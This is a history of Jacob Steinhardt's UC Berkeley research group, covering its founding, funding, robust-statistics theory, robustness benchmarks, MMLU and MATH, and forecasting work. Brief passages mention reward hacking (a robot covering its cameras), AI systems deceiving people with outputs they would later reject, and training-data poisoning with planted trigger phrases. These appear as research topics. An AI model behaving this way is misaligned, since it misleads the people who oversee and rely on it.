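# Jacob Steinhardt's research group at UC Berkeley: how it began and how its work changed

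## How the group was founded, staffed and funded

Jacob Steinhardt's research group at the University of California, Berkeley studies how to make machine learning systems reliable and understand what they do. Steinhardt, a computer scientist with a post in the statistics department, started it in autumn 2019. Its early papers relied on mathematical proof. Later ones introduced tests that AI developers use to compare their models, and much of the recent work consists of experiments on language models.

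A machine learning system learns a task from examples, its training data. Researchers then score it on new examples, the test data. The score is a good guide to later performance only if later conditions resemble the test, and often they don't. For example, a program that learned to recognise animals from daytime photographs may have to work at night. Researchers call a difference between the training data and the data a system encounters in use a distribution shift. Robustness is how well a system keeps working under such a shift, or when someone has corrupted its data or is attacking it. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks for scoring and comparing models.

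Language models are programs that learn from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, which lets them answer questions and write. Each is a neural network, which computes many intermediate numbers, called activations, as it processes an input. Interpretability research tries to explain a model's behaviour from these internal workings.

### The route to Berkeley

Steinhardt entered MIT expecting to become a mathematics professor and work on graph theory. He described how his plans changed in a 2021 podcast interview, Imbue's *Jacob Steinhardt, UC Berkeley*. The account is his own recollection, but it is not especially flattering, since he dwells on the topics that did not work out.

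After a summer of research in combinatorics, Steinhardt wondered what impact the work had. He took classes in economics, biology and cognitive science, and entered a robotics contest in which his team built a ball-collecting robot. Its giant wheels were meant to roll over obstacles, but a little friction could stop them. Cognitive science and robotics both seemed to him to lack foundations, and he thought machine learning might be what was missing. By 2011 he also believed that AI would change the world enormously within 50 or 100 years. He had read that it could be very dangerous and that it could be one of the best technologies ever. He was unsure which to believe, but thought it was important to find out.

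At Stanford, where Percy Liang supervised his PhD, Steinhardt first worked on inference under limited computation, or how a person or program should reason without time to examine every possibility. Machine translation was a typical case because a sentence has too many possible translations for a program to search them all. Deep learning then removed most of the difficulty. A neural network builds the translation word by word and keeps the information it needs in its internal state, so it doesn't have to search. Steinhardt still liked his papers on the subject but told Imbue that it had been "a very poorly chosen topic in terms of timeliness".

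He was meanwhile looking for a way to work on the risks of AI, and first tried to work out how to specify formally what a system should do. That proved too hard, so he asked a looser question, which was what makes ordinary software dependable. Part of his answer was that users know when it should work and when it should not. Machine learning systems come with a much weaker assurance, which is that they should work if the test data come from the same distribution as the training data. That condition is demanding, and nobody can check it by looking at a single input because it concerns the data as a whole.

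A second argument also led Steinhardt to robustness. He thought AI systems might struggle to do what humans want because their mistakes about human values could go uncorrected in new situations. People who worry about AI often point to the complexity of human wants, but he did not think complexity was enough, since the world is complicated too and systems learn about it from data. A system with mistaken beliefs about the world keeps receiving new observations that can correct them, while corrections to a mistaken idea of what people want have to come from people. Those corrections may be scarce, especially if the system is smarter than people or acts too fast for them to follow. What it learned about human values in familiar situations would then have to hold up in unfamiliar ones, which is a problem of robustness. The strength of the argument depends on how scarce the feedback turns out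 to be, and Steinhardt said only that it might be scarce.

The same concern with turning large worries into workable research runs through *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper. On his old Stanford page Steinhardt lists its six authors as Dario Amodei, Chris Olah, himself, Paul Christiano, John Schulman and Dan Mané. The paper sets out five problems and illustrates them with an imaginary cleaning robot:

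- The robot might knock over a vase because that is the quickest way to the dirt (side effects).
- It might cover its own cameras so that it sees no mess (reward hacking).
- Its owners cannot check everything it does, so it has to learn from limited supervision (scalable oversight).
- It should not find out by experiment what a wet mop does to an electrical socket (safe exploration).
- Habits that were safe in the building where it learned may be dangerous in another (distribution shift).

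LawZero, an AI safety nonprofit, says in its short biography *Jacob Steinhardt* that he "wrote" this paper, but he was one of six authors.

By the end of his doctorate, Steinhardt had moved from studying distribution shift to studying adversaries, people who tamper with a system's inputs or its training data. He came to the problem of corrupted training data through crowdsourcing. When machines learn what humans want from large numbers of human judgements, some of those judgements will be wrong, and the mathematics for handling these errors turned out to apply to any corrupted training data. This work became the core of his thesis, *Robust Learning: Information Theory and Algorithms*. He credits his research from the last two years of his doctorate with most of what got him an academic job.

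Before starting at Berkeley, Steinhardt spent four months at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving, then two months on holiday and six months at OpenAI. A team at OpenAI had built tools for picturing what the parts of an image-recognition network respond to, and Steinhardt tried them on networks they were not designed for. The pictures made little sense for networks trained on a reduced version of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, but were much more meaningful for networks trained on the full collection. He guessed that a network can use many different features to tell a bird from a cat, but needs particular ones to tell two breeds of cat apart. These experiments were informal and he reported no measurements, but he came away convinced that some effects appear only at large scale, and much keener on large experiments than he had been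 as a student.

### The first years and the people

In March 2020, six months after arriving at Berkeley, Steinhardt more or less stopped machine learning research and worked on COVID for three months. He had chosen AI because of its risks to society, and he reasoned that the pandemic was such a risk already under way. He found that many volunteers were already working on COVID and that good ideas did not reliably get noticed in time to matter. He came to admire the people who had spent a decade developing mRNA vaccines before anyone needed one. In 2021 he told Imbue that most of his students had never been inside a computer science building at Berkeley.

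Dan Hendrycks had the largest influence on the group's early direction. He was already a Berkeley doctoral student and collecting data sets when Steinhardt arrived. Hendrycks's own page lists Dawn Song and Steinhardt as his advisers, and he went on to direct the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. Asked about the many data sets in the group's papers, Steinhardt gave Hendrycks most of the credit and said he would probably stop producing them once Hendrycks graduated, because he would no longer have an interested student. He also said that most of the effort on a paper testing whether models can predict ordinary moral judgements had gone into deciding what the tasks should be, and that basically all the credit for that belonged to Hendrycks and the other lead author, Collin Burns. The LawZero biography, again less reliable than Steinhardt's own account, says that he "designed" MMLU, a well-known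 multiple-choice test from the same period.

Professors often shared students. The title page of Alexander Wei's thesis, *Learning and Decision-Making in Complex Environments* (2023), lists Nika Haghtalab and Steinhardt as joint chairs of the committee. *Ph.D. Dissertations* (2026), a list of that year's Berkeley theses, lists Steinhardt as the only adviser for Alexander Pan's thesis, *Understanding Misalignment in AI Agents*.

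Steinhardt has many co-authors besides these students. ML Anthology's index page *Steinhardt, Jacob* lists 80 publications under his name, including one that Erik Jones wrote with Steinhardt and Anca Dragan, another Berkeley professor. Ruiqi Zhong, Meena Jagadeesan and Jiahai Feng also wrote papers with him as doctoral students at Berkeley. A joint paper is weaker evidence of belonging to the group than a thesis committee is, and because so many projects are shared, it is often a matter of judgment whether to call a result the group's own.

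### Money

Open Philanthropy has been the group's main funder on record. It recommends grants, and a foundation, Good Ventures, publishes them. The first grant came in December 2019, a few months into Steinhardt's appointment, and provided $1,111,000 over three years to pay for students, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — AI Safety Research (2019)*. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Course Development Support (Jacob Steinhardt)* lists a grant of $53,983 in August 2021 for a forecasting course he was developing with Danny Hernandez and Yan Zhang. In November 2022 Open Philanthropy added $100,000 to run the lab.

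The two largest grants were for computing. In March 2022 Hofvarpnir Studios received $1,443,540 to build and maintain a cluster for Steinhardt's lab, which researchers at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence would also use, according to Good Ventures' *Hofvarpnir Studios — Compute Cluster for AI Safety Research*. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Compute Resources for AI Safety Research* records a May 2025 grant of $2,587,634 over three years for the lab to buy computing power. The five grants total about $5.3 million, and roughly three-quarters of that is for computing, which a group that mainly proved theorems would have had little use for.

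Steinhardt had worked for Open Philanthropy before it funded him. He consulted for it part-time as a graduate student, spent the four months after his doctorate there, and was still a technical adviser to it as a Berkeley professor, according to *Jacob Steinhardt, PhD*, a profile by the Hertz Foundation, the charity that made him a fellow in 2012. Open Philanthropy therefore knew him and his views well before it backed him, and its funding should not count as an outsider's judgment of the quality of his research. These ties don't show much more than that. Open Philanthropy names Daniel Dewey as the investigator for the 2019 grant, and the terms were loose. Steinhardt could fund students to work on robustness, on learning human values, on combining people's preferences and on "other areas of machine learning", and the terms did not tie the money to particular findings. Most likely, a funder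 worried about advanced AI chose a researcher who already shared that worry.

Steinhardt has also had support from AI2050, a programme of the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences, which made him an early-career fellow in 2023. According to Schmidt Sciences (*Jacob Steinhardt*), his project is to build AI systems that discover and explain important facts about other AI systems, and ways to check those explanations without trusting the systems that produced them.

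### How he runs the group

Much of Steinhardt's approach to running a group comes from labs he had seen. As a student he worked in Russ Tedrake's robotics group at MIT, where people interrupted so often that speakers usually got through only half their slides. He thought the interruptions made discussions deeper, and that they worked because the group was small and close enough for a speaker to feel able to tell a colleague to shut up. He learned from Liang to question a student's idea until the reason for the project was clear, though he admits it is hard to do this without discouraging the student. He admired Pieter Abbeel, another Berkeley professor, for setting up ways for students to learn from one another, since students have more time for each other than any adviser has for them. In 2021 he was still setting up such arrangements himself and finding it a lot of work.

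Two years later he published *Principles for Productive Group Meetings* (jsteinhardt, 2023), a document he had written for the group. In it he asks members to take risks, question prevailing opinions, and argue in order to understand rather than to win. He suggests that someone who never looks silly, or never annoys anyone, is probably not taking enough risks. He also warns against sweeping dismissals. When he was a PhD student, he dropped at least one valuable project because a senior person kept saying that research was pointless unless industry cared about it. He doubts the person meant this literally.

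The rest of the document is about what counts as an explanation. He argues that listeners have a right to understand what they hear, and that speakers should admit what they don't understand themselves. His example is a trick that improves a system's results for no obvious reason. He thinks it is better to add that nobody knows why the trick works than to report only that it does, and better still to describe what the team tried in order to find out, including the attempts that failed.

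He tries to hold written work to a similar standard. He had written *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* with Zachary Lipton, which criticises papers that present speculation as explanation, use mathematics to impress, or credit a new method with gains that came from careful tuning. He told Imbue that he has to fight these habits in his own group, especially among junior students eager to publish a first paper. He also wants experiments repeated with different random starting points, data sets and models. He estimates that preparing an experiment takes at least ten times as long as running the final version, so trying ten settings instead of one is practical. Apparent trends sometimes disappear when more settings are tried.

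He said in the same interview that a research leader has to think about what the lab should be working on in a year's time, because building intuition in a new area can take that long. Since October 2024 he has also been chief executive of Transluce, a nonprofit AI research lab he co-founded, while keeping his Berkeley post. A conference biography, SCAI's *Jacob STEINHARDT* (2025), lists him as an associate professor in statistics and in electrical engineering and computer sciences, while an undated first-person biography, MATS's *Jacob Steinhardt*, still lists him as an assistant professor.

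## Proofs about corrupted data, and the tests of robustness that followed

The core theory in Steinhardt's thesis is about learning when a fraction ε of the training data is arbitrarily wrong and the learner does not know which part. The bad points may be honest mistakes, or an adversary who knows the learner's method may have chosen them to defeat it. *Resilience* (Steinhardt, Charikar and Valiant, 2017) describes this as a game in which Alice receives a set of good points, mixes in bad ones and passes everything to Bob, who has to estimate the mean of the good points. All three authors were at Stanford when they wrote the paper.

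Bob can't rely on the plain mean, because Alice can move it as far as she likes by changing a single number. If he has 100 numbers and she changes one of them by 1,000, the mean moves by 10.

Bob could throw out any point that lies far from the others. This works tolerably when each point has one or two measurements, but it gets worse as the number of measurements, or dimensions, grows. If there are d independent measurements, each with a standard deviation of 1, a typical good point lies about √d from the mean, because small deviations in many directions add up. Alice can put all her points at that same distance in a single direction, and none will look unusually far away. With 10,000 dimensions and a tenth of the data bad, her points sit 100 units out and pull the mean by 10 units, which is ten times the standard deviation of the good data in that direction. Steinhardt told Imbue that statisticians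 had thought about robust estimation a lot in the 1980s, but many of their estimators scaled poorly with dimension, which can run into the millions in modern machine learning.

### Resilience and the overlap argument

Steinhardt and his co-authors looked for a property of the good data that would make Bob's task possible. They call a set of points (σ, ε)-resilient if every subset containing at least a 1 − ε fraction of them has a mean within σ of the mean of the whole set. Deleting a small fraction of the points therefore barely moves the mean, even if an enemy picks which ones to delete.

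Suppose Bob has 100 points, 10 of them bad, and the 90 good ones are resilient to losing one ninth of their number. He searches for any set of 90 points with the same resilience. He is sure to find one because the good points qualify, but his set may contain some of Alice's points. Any two sets of 90 chosen from the 100 points share at least 80. Deleting at most one ninth of either the good set or Bob's set leaves these shared points, so their mean lies within σ of both the true mean and Bob's answer. Bob's answer is therefore at most 2σ from the true mean. The argument works for any ε below one half, provided the good points are resilient to losing a fraction ε/(1 − ε) of their number.

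The size of σ depends on the data. If the good points have a standard deviation of at most s in every direction, the mean of any fraction δ of them is at most s/√δ from the centre, because a larger offset would push the variance above s². Deleting those points therefore moves the mean of the rest by at most s√δ/(1 − δ). When δ is one ninth, this bound is three eighths of s, so Bob's error is at most twice that, or three quarters of s, in any number of dimensions.

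The overlap argument proves that a good estimate exists but doesn't give a practical way to find it. There are about 17 trillion ways to choose 90 points out of 100, and Bob would have to check many subsets of each. The paper also contains a fast algorithm, which works when the good data have limited variance and has an error proportional to √ε. Other researchers had already come close to an error proportional to ε, but only by assuming that the good data followed a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. When ε is 1%, √ε is 10%, which is ten times larger.

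Steinhardt's thesis, *Robust learning* (2018), follows the same order. It first uses resilience to establish when learning is possible, then develops two families of efficient algorithms and applies them to estimating means, clustering and fitting models.

### When most of the data are bad

The overlap argument works only if most of the points are good. If half are bad, Alice can copy the good data and shift the copy, and Bob can't tell which is the original. In *Learning from Untrusted Data* (2016), Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant therefore produced a short list of answers, at least one of which is accurate, instead of a single answer. Balcan and colleagues had introduced such lists in 2008, but their guarantees held only when few points were bad, and were weak in high dimensions.

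Steinhardt gave Imbue an example in which two thirds of the data are bad. If the points fall into three equal groups that all look reasonable, a learner can fit one model to each group, and one of the three will be right. More generally, bad points that resemble the good ones can bias the answer only a little, while bad points that would bias it a lot look different enough for an algorithm to separate them. The error grows as the share of good data, α, shrinks, roughly in proportion to 1/√α, so it is about five times larger when 1% of the data are good than when 25% are.

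To choose from the list, Charikar and colleagues proposed using a small sample that people have checked carefully, an approach they called semi-verified learning. The number of checked points needed grows only with the logarithm of the list's length. An organisation could in principle make a huge set of unreliable crowdsourced labels usable by checking a few of them. Steinhardt thought this work on mostly bad data surprised people more than anything else in the area, though he told Imbue that its practical significance was "not totally clear".

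### Sever

Speed was one obstacle to using these results. The general algorithm in *Learning from Untrusted Data* has to solve a very large optimisation problem, and it loses accuracy even when the data are clean. *Sever* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) offered a method that wraps around ordinary training. Its six authors are listed alphabetically, so the order does not show who led the work. Steinhardt worked on it as a Stanford student.

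The method relies on gradients. A data point's gradient is the direction and strength with which that point would push the model's parameters if training continued. Sever works as follows:

1. Train the model in the usual way on all the data.
2. Compute each point's gradient at the trained model and subtract the average gradient.
3. Find the single direction along which these gradients vary most.
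4. Score each point by the square of its gradient's length along that direction.
5. Remove points with the highest scores, retrain, and repeat.

Outliers can change the model a lot only if their gradients are large and point the same way, which makes the variance unusually high in one direction. Measuring each gradient's overall size would not reveal this, for the same reason that Bob's use of distance from the mean failed.

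Diakonikolas and colleagues tested Sever on a spam filter trained on 4,137 emails from the energy company Enron, each represented by 5,116 numbers. With clean data, the filter misclassified 3% of test emails. They then added outliers equal to 1% of the data, trying 96 settings of an attack algorithm. Sever's worst error was 7.34%, compared with 13.43% to 20.48% for the simpler defences. At 3% outliers, its worst error rose to 13.53%. The error stayed below about 7% in 42 of 48 attacks. In the other six, some outliers were correctly classified at first, so they had no gradient and Sever didn't detect them until it had removed the others. Adding a third round of removal to the original two brought the error in all six cases down to 7.4% or less.

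These are good results against strong attacks, but the researchers added the third round after seeing what had gone wrong. They also chose how many points to remove using the true fraction of outliers, which a real defender would not know. Sever's advantage was smaller on a drug-discovery task with 10% outliers, where its mean squared error was 1.42, compared with 1.51 for the best other method.

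### What continued at Berkeley

At Berkeley, Steinhardt, Banghua Zhu and Jiantao Jiao extended resilience from means to other quantities, such as the line that best fits a set of points. Their 2019 paper, *Generalized Resilience and Robust Statistics*, uses two conditions. The best parameters for the full data must still do well after someone deletes a small fraction of the data, and any parameters that do well on the reduced data must also do well on the full data. The overlap argument then works much as before.

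They also allowed a different kind of corruption, in which every point may be slightly wrong, as with a badly calibrated instrument, but the average distance that the points move is limited. The mean cannot move further than that limit, but the spread of the data can change much more. If the limit is ε, an adversary can move a fraction p of the points by ε/p each and leave the rest alone. This can add about ε²/p to the variance, an amount that grows without limit as p shrinks. Zhu and colleagues gave the first guarantees for estimating spread and fitting lines under this kind of corruption from a finite sample. They concentrated on how much data an estimator needs, and only some of their estimators are fast to compute.

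### Certified defences

An adversary can also alter the inputs to a finished model instead of the training data. Changes to an image that people can't see can make a neural network misclassify it, and researchers call such images adversarial examples. Around 2018, new attacks kept breaking published defences. In *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) tried to end this cycle with a proof that covers every attack of a given kind.

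The proof bounds how quickly the network's preference for a wrong answer can rise anywhere within the range of allowed changes. Computing the exact maximum is too hard, so the researchers replaced it with an easier problem whose answer is always at least as large. They then trained the network to keep this bound low. On handwritten digits, their network misclassified 4.2% of clean images, and the proof guaranteed that no attack changing each pixel by at most 0.1 could raise the error above 35%. The strongest attack they tried raised it to about 16%, so the true worst-case error was between about 16% and 35%.

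The network had only one hidden layer. In *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) moved to a four-layer network and certified an error of at most 18%, while an actual attack produced an error of 9%. The calculation took about 25 minutes per image, and their method could not yet handle the larger convolutional networks that do better on images. A rival method by Zico Kolter and Eric Wong could handle those networks, and it certified an error of at most 5.7% on the same digits. More fundamentally, a certificate covers only the changes it specifies. A real attacker might stick a conspicuous patch on a road sign, and nobody had a good mathematical description of everything such an attacker might do.

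### Testing image classifiers

Dan Hendrycks led work at Berkeley on data sets that tested robustness with real photographs but offered no guarantees. In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) collected unaltered pictures that people find easy and classifiers get wrong. They downloaded images of 200 kinds of object and discarded those that a common network, ResNet-50, recognised. This left 8,925 of 81,413 dragonfly photographs. A further step to vary the mistakes reduced these to 1,452, from which graduate students picked 80 clear ones by hand. The finished set, ImageNet-A, has 7,500 images.

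A ResNet-50 trained from scratch scored 2.17% on it, while the researchers estimated human accuracy at about 90%. The score is low partly because they had selected images that this kind of network misclassifies, so it does not mean that such networks fail on 98% of ordinary photographs. DenseNet-121, a different design that played no part in the selection, also scored about 2%, which is better evidence of a general weakness. Training on distorted copies of images, a technique called data augmentation, raised ResNet-50's accuracy to 7.3% at best, and ten times more labelled data raised it to 11.41%. The best result the researchers highlighted, 28.2%, came from a vision transformer, a newer design.

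By then researchers disagreed about what, if anything, makes image models more robust. In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020) tried to settle this with four new data sets and four proposed remedies. One set, ImageNet-R, contains 30,000 paintings, toys, cartoons and other renditions of familiar objects. The others contain blurry photographs, clothing seen from different angles and distances, and shopfronts from Google Street View. The table shows the error rate on ImageNet-R with one version of each remedy, and whether that type of remedy helped on two of the other sets.

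| Remedy | Error on ImageNet-R | Blurry photographs | Clothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ResNet-50) | 63.9% | – | – |
| Ten times more labelled data | 62.8% | Helped | Little effect |
| Self-attention, which relates distant parts of an image | 63.2% | Helped | Little effect |
| A larger network | 58.7% | Helped | Little effect |
| Data augmentation (two methods combined) | 53.2% | Helped | Little effect |

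No remedy worked in every test. A network trained on North American pictures of shopfronts had an error rate of 27.2% on North American shopfronts and 56.7% on French ones, and the best augmentation method reduced the French figure only to 55.4%. Changing the year or the camera hardly affected the error. Augmentation did help with both renditions and real blur, which refuted a claim that remedies developed on artificially damaged images never help with real changes. Google kept each version of the shopfront images for only 30 days, so the researchers could not test every remedy on them.

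In one result in the appendix, a network first trained on about a billion Instagram pictures had an error rate of 24.2% on ImageNet-R, compared with 57.5% for the same network without that training. Hendrycks and colleagues did not count this as a clear gain in robustness, because Instagram is full of artwork and the network may have seen similar pictures before.

All these scores are for networks from 2021 or earlier. Steinhardt told Imbue in 2021 that vision tasks were "falling like flies" and that he could not think of one that had lasted more than a year.

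### Why the emphasis moved

Steinhardt had gone into robustness partly because machine learning systems did badly on unfamiliar inputs. GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, handled such inputs better than he expected. He told Imbue that it still did worse on them than on familiar ones, but that a great deal of data seemed to have overcome much of the problem.

Research on scaling laws, which describe how a model's error falls as its data and size increase, also changed Steinhardt's view of theory. In classical statistics, error can fall as slowly as the amount of data raised to the power −1/d, where d is the number of dimensions. With a million dimensions, halving the error would take 2^1,000,000 times as much data, and he had given up on that kind of analysis. Neural networks followed a similar curve with a far better exponent. Even with an exponent of 0.05, one of the lowest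 he had seen, halving the error takes about a million (2²⁰) times the resources. Model sizes were then growing tenfold a year, which would produce a millionfold increase in six years, though he did not expect such growth to last.

He also thought that training on huge amounts of data might stop helping in situations unlike anything in the data. The Instagram result raises the same doubt, since a network can do well on a test meant to use unfamiliar images because it has already trained on similar ones.

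Scale also does little to weaken the argument for worst-case guarantees against adversaries. The improvements that impressed Steinhardt were on data that nobody had chosen in order to cause harm. Zhu and colleagues note that if an adversary controls a fixed fraction ε of the training data, some error that depends on ε typically remains even with unlimited samples. This matters for language models because their developers train them on far more text than anyone can check.

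Theorists are still working on semi-verified learning. Earlier algorithms produced only rough lists of answers, so even someone with enough trusted data to pick the best answer on a list would be left with a large error. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) studies how much more accurate the lists can be.

Existing guarantees would not fully protect a language model from corrupted training data. Sever's experiments used linear models, and for neural networks its theorem guarantees only that training ends at a point where small adjustments no longer help much, which may not be a good model. The guarantee also concerns average error, and a model with low average error could still misbehave whenever its input contains one rare phrase that an attacker planted in the training data.

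## Benchmarks and forecasts of AI progress

Steinhardt told Imbue that by 2021 he was "really obsessed" with measurement, and explained why by comparing AI with climate change. Temperature records showed a warming trend well before regular heat waves and fires made it hard to deny. The records also made those later disasters more convincing, because people could see them as part of a trend rather than isolated bad luck. Steinhardt wanted AI researchers to do something similar by deciding what might worry them, finding reliable ways to measure it, and forecasting how the measurements would change. He particularly wanted to know when abilities might jump, since smooth progress is easier to prepare for.

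Some of what Steinhardt wanted to measure had no good test. One example was deception, by which he meant a system learning to produce things that people approve of at first but would reject after more thought. Researchers could look for this in a news feed by recording whether someone clicks on an article, asking them after 30 seconds of thought why they liked it, and asking again a week later. If the answers diverged more as models improved, that would be a warning sign.

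General knowledge and mathematics were easier to test. The group and its collaborators published a benchmark for each, and Hendrycks led both.

### MMLU

MMLU, published in 2020, has 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, including law, medicine and primary-school mathematics. Students collected them by hand from practice exams and other free material online. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%.

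Hendrycks and colleagues wanted to test what a model had learned from general text, so they did not first train it on thousands of similar questions. They gave it five solved examples from a subject, followed by a new question, and took as its answer the letter from A to D to which the model assigned the highest probability.

The smaller versions of GPT-3 did about as well as guessing. The largest scored 43.9%, above the 34.5% for crowd workers without special training but far below the researchers' estimate of 89.8% for experts in each field. It scored 69% on US foreign policy but 26% on college chemistry. It was also badly calibrated, with its confidence differing from its accuracy by as much as 24 percentage points in some subjects. Steinhardt found this frustrating. Language models learn by assigning probabilities to words, which ought to reward calibration, but he told Imbue that one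 or two simple ideas had helped a bit and nothing else had.

*Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema et al., 2024), a study led from the University of Edinburgh, rechecked 100 questions in each MMLU subject and estimated that 6.49% of all the benchmark's questions contain an error, such as a wrong official answer, several right answers or wording too vague to answer. It found problems in 57% of the virology questions it checked. Such errors mattered little when the best model scored 44%, but above 90%, a gap of one or two points between models may reflect errors in the answer key as much as differences in the models' abilities.

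### MATH

MATH (2021) contains 12,500 problems from American high-school mathematics competitions, 5,000 of them reserved for testing. A model has to write its own answer, and a program checks whether it matches the official one, ignoring differences in formatting. Each problem comes with a full written solution that models can learn from.

The best score in the original paper was 6.9%, from a version of GPT-2 that the researchers had trained on mathematics. GPT-3, which is more than a hundred times larger, scored 5.2% after seeing a few examples. On a sample of 20 problems, a computer science PhD student who did not especially like mathematics scored 40%, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad scored 90%.

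The researchers estimated that, if the trend with model size continued, a model would need about 10³⁵ parameters to reach 40%, whereas GPT-3 has fewer than 10¹². They concluded that larger models alone would not be enough and that the field would probably need new methods. At least one person told the group that the data set was pointless because it was far too hard for current models, and Steinhardt had been somewhat worried about that himself.

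About 15 months later, in June 2022, Google's Minerva became the first model to pass 40%, scoring 50.3% with 540 billion parameters. It had trained on far more mathematical text, wrote out its reasoning before answering, and chose the most common of many attempted answers. Writing out the steps had lowered the scores of the much weaker models in the original paper. Models improved sooner than the forecast of 10³⁵ parameters suggested, although they did need more than size, as the paper had predicted.

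MMLU and MATH are no longer much use for comparing the strongest models. OpenAI's o1 had already scored about 92% on MMLU and 95% on problems from MATH in September 2024. The comparison with climate records is weakest here because a benchmark, unlike a thermometer, stops measuring progress once models get nearly everything right, and its replacement uses a different scale.

### Paying people to predict the scores

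In August 2021 the group started a contest to forecast progress on four benchmarks. Two were MATH and MMLU. The third tested whether a model could recognise actions in short videos, and the fourth tested whether it could classify small images after an adversary had altered them slightly. Forecasters on the platform Hypermind predicted the best published result on each benchmark as of 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. Each benchmark had a prize pool of $5,000.

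Forecasters had to submit full probability distributions, which show how much a given result should surprise them. If the result is 68%, a forecast of 57% can be reasonable with a wide spread but is badly wrong with a narrow one.

For June 2022, the forecasters predicted 12.7% on MATH and 57.1% on MMLU. The results were 50.3% and about 68%, both far out in the tails of the forecasters' distributions. Progress was slightly faster than they expected on video and slightly slower on the altered images. Steinhardt took this as a sign that abilities were growing faster than expected and robustness more slowly. The contest had only one robustness benchmark, so there was little evidence for the conclusion about robustness.

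An accident of timing also exaggerated the forecasters' error on MATH. Google published Minerva's result on the day the question closed, and the previous record was about 7%. If the question had closed a day earlier, the forecast would have been too optimistic. The MMLU forecast does not have this problem.

The forecasting platform, Hypermind, also limited how wide some distributions could be, so forecasters could not always express as much doubt as they felt. Eli Lifland, an experienced forecaster who took part, thought there was about a 40% chance that this limit explained why the MMLU result fell outside his 90% range. He did not think it explained the MATH result, which he wrote would very probably have been above his 95th percentile even without the limit.

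Steinhardt had another reason to think the surprise was real. He had separately paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record, about $2,500 to predict the MATH score for 2026, using software that didn't limit how wide their forecast could be. Minerva's 50.3% was at about the 75th percentile of their forecast for 2026, so it would presumably have been at a much higher percentile of a forecast for 2022.

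Good forecasters with better tools also expected slower progress, but a more accurate forecast may have been possible. One reader of Steinhardt's blog pointed out that researchers had tried very few methods on MATH by mid-2021, which was a reason to forecast a wide range of possible scores. Scores on an earlier language test, LAMBADA, had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year of its release. The reader admitted to making this argument with hindsight.

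Steinhardt suspected that most machine learning researchers would have done even worse. He had found the forecasters' prediction that models would score above 50% on MATH by 2025 surprisingly high, and he considered himself more optimistic about progress than most of his colleagues. But they had not recorded any predictions, so he was relying on conversations.

### The second round and after

In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own forecasts of the MATH and MMLU results for June 2023 and explained his reasons. The MATH result was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his distribution, and the MMLU result was 86.4%, at the 66th, so he had slightly overestimated progress on MATH and underestimated it on MMLU. He judged that the crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, had done slightly better than he had. Hypermind's range included the MATH result but was again far off on MMLU, even though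 its forecasters had an extra month and could read his predictions.

Steinhardt warned that two questions are a small sample, but because he had published his reasoning, he could check whether he had been right for the right reasons. He had expected larger models, more mathematical training data and better step-by-step reasoning to raise the MATH score. Larger models and better reasoning probably did. He had forgotten that newer models would also train on more general text, and that a new record-setting model might use less mathematical data than Minerva, which seems to have happened.

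The contest's rules also affected the official result. OpenAI's *Let's Verify Step by Step*, the paper with the 69.6% result, also described a method that scored about 10 points higher, but that method used training data the contest did not allow. A few weeks after the deadline, a version of GPT-4 that could run code reached 84.3%. The question excluded such tools because a short script can solve some competition problems by trying a thousand possible answers. For someone who wants to know what AI can do in practice, the 84.3% result might matter more than the official one.

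Steinhardt's median forecast for MATH in June 2024 was 80.7%, and his 95th percentile was 97.5%. That spring, Google reported that a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro specialised in mathematics scored 80.6%, and 91.1% when a second model picked the best of 256 attempts. Both scores are well within his range. By June 2025, leading models were scoring above 95% on the 500 MATH problems that developers usually use, while the original Hypermind forecast for that date had been a little over 50%.

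A larger tournament supports the view that forecasters were too cautious about AI. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, asked specialists and superforecasters, people with excellent records on general questions, about AI and other global risks. Superforecasters' first MATH forecasts for 2024 had a 95th percentile of 55%, apparently because many had not noticed Minerva. They later raised them. When the institute scored the tournament in 2025, it looked at how much probability each group had given to what actually happened:

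| Result | AI specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| AI wins gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The specialists did better on all three, contrary to what Steinhardt had suspected after the first round. He thought effort might explain it, since people probably take more care with formal forecasts when money is at stake than with casual remarks. Specialists may also have known more. One participant in both this tournament and the Hypermind contest had learned GPT-4's MMLU score months before the public and skipped those questions for that reason, which not everyone would have done.

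### Teaching language models to forecast

AI might eventually help people forecast AI progress. In 2022 Steinhardt, Hendrycks and colleagues, with Andy Zou as first author, released Autocast, a set of thousands of questions from forecasting tournaments and a large collection of news articles. The articles were sorted by date so that a model could practise on past events using only news available at the time. The best model got about 65% of the yes-or-no questions right, compared with about 92% for the human crowd. Steinhardt noted that AI had looked just as hopeless at mathematics a year earlier, and wondered whether its forecasting would improve as quickly as its mathematics had.

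The group's next attempt came in February 2024. In *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, Danny Halawi, Fred Zhang, Chen Yueh-Han and Steinhardt built a system around GPT-4. It answers a question in five steps:

1. A language model writes search queries, sometimes after splitting the question into smaller ones.
2. The system retrieves news articles published before the date of the forecast.
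3. A model rates each article for relevance and summarises the best ones.
4. Two versions of GPT-4 read the summaries, argue for and against the event, and give several probabilities.
5. The system combines these into one forecast, giving less weight to extreme values.

The researchers had trained one of the two versions on examples of good forecasting written by GPT-4. They generated many answers to past questions and kept those whose forecasts were more accurate than the human crowd's. They discarded any that were too far from the crowd's forecast, because training on lucky guesses would make the model overconfident.

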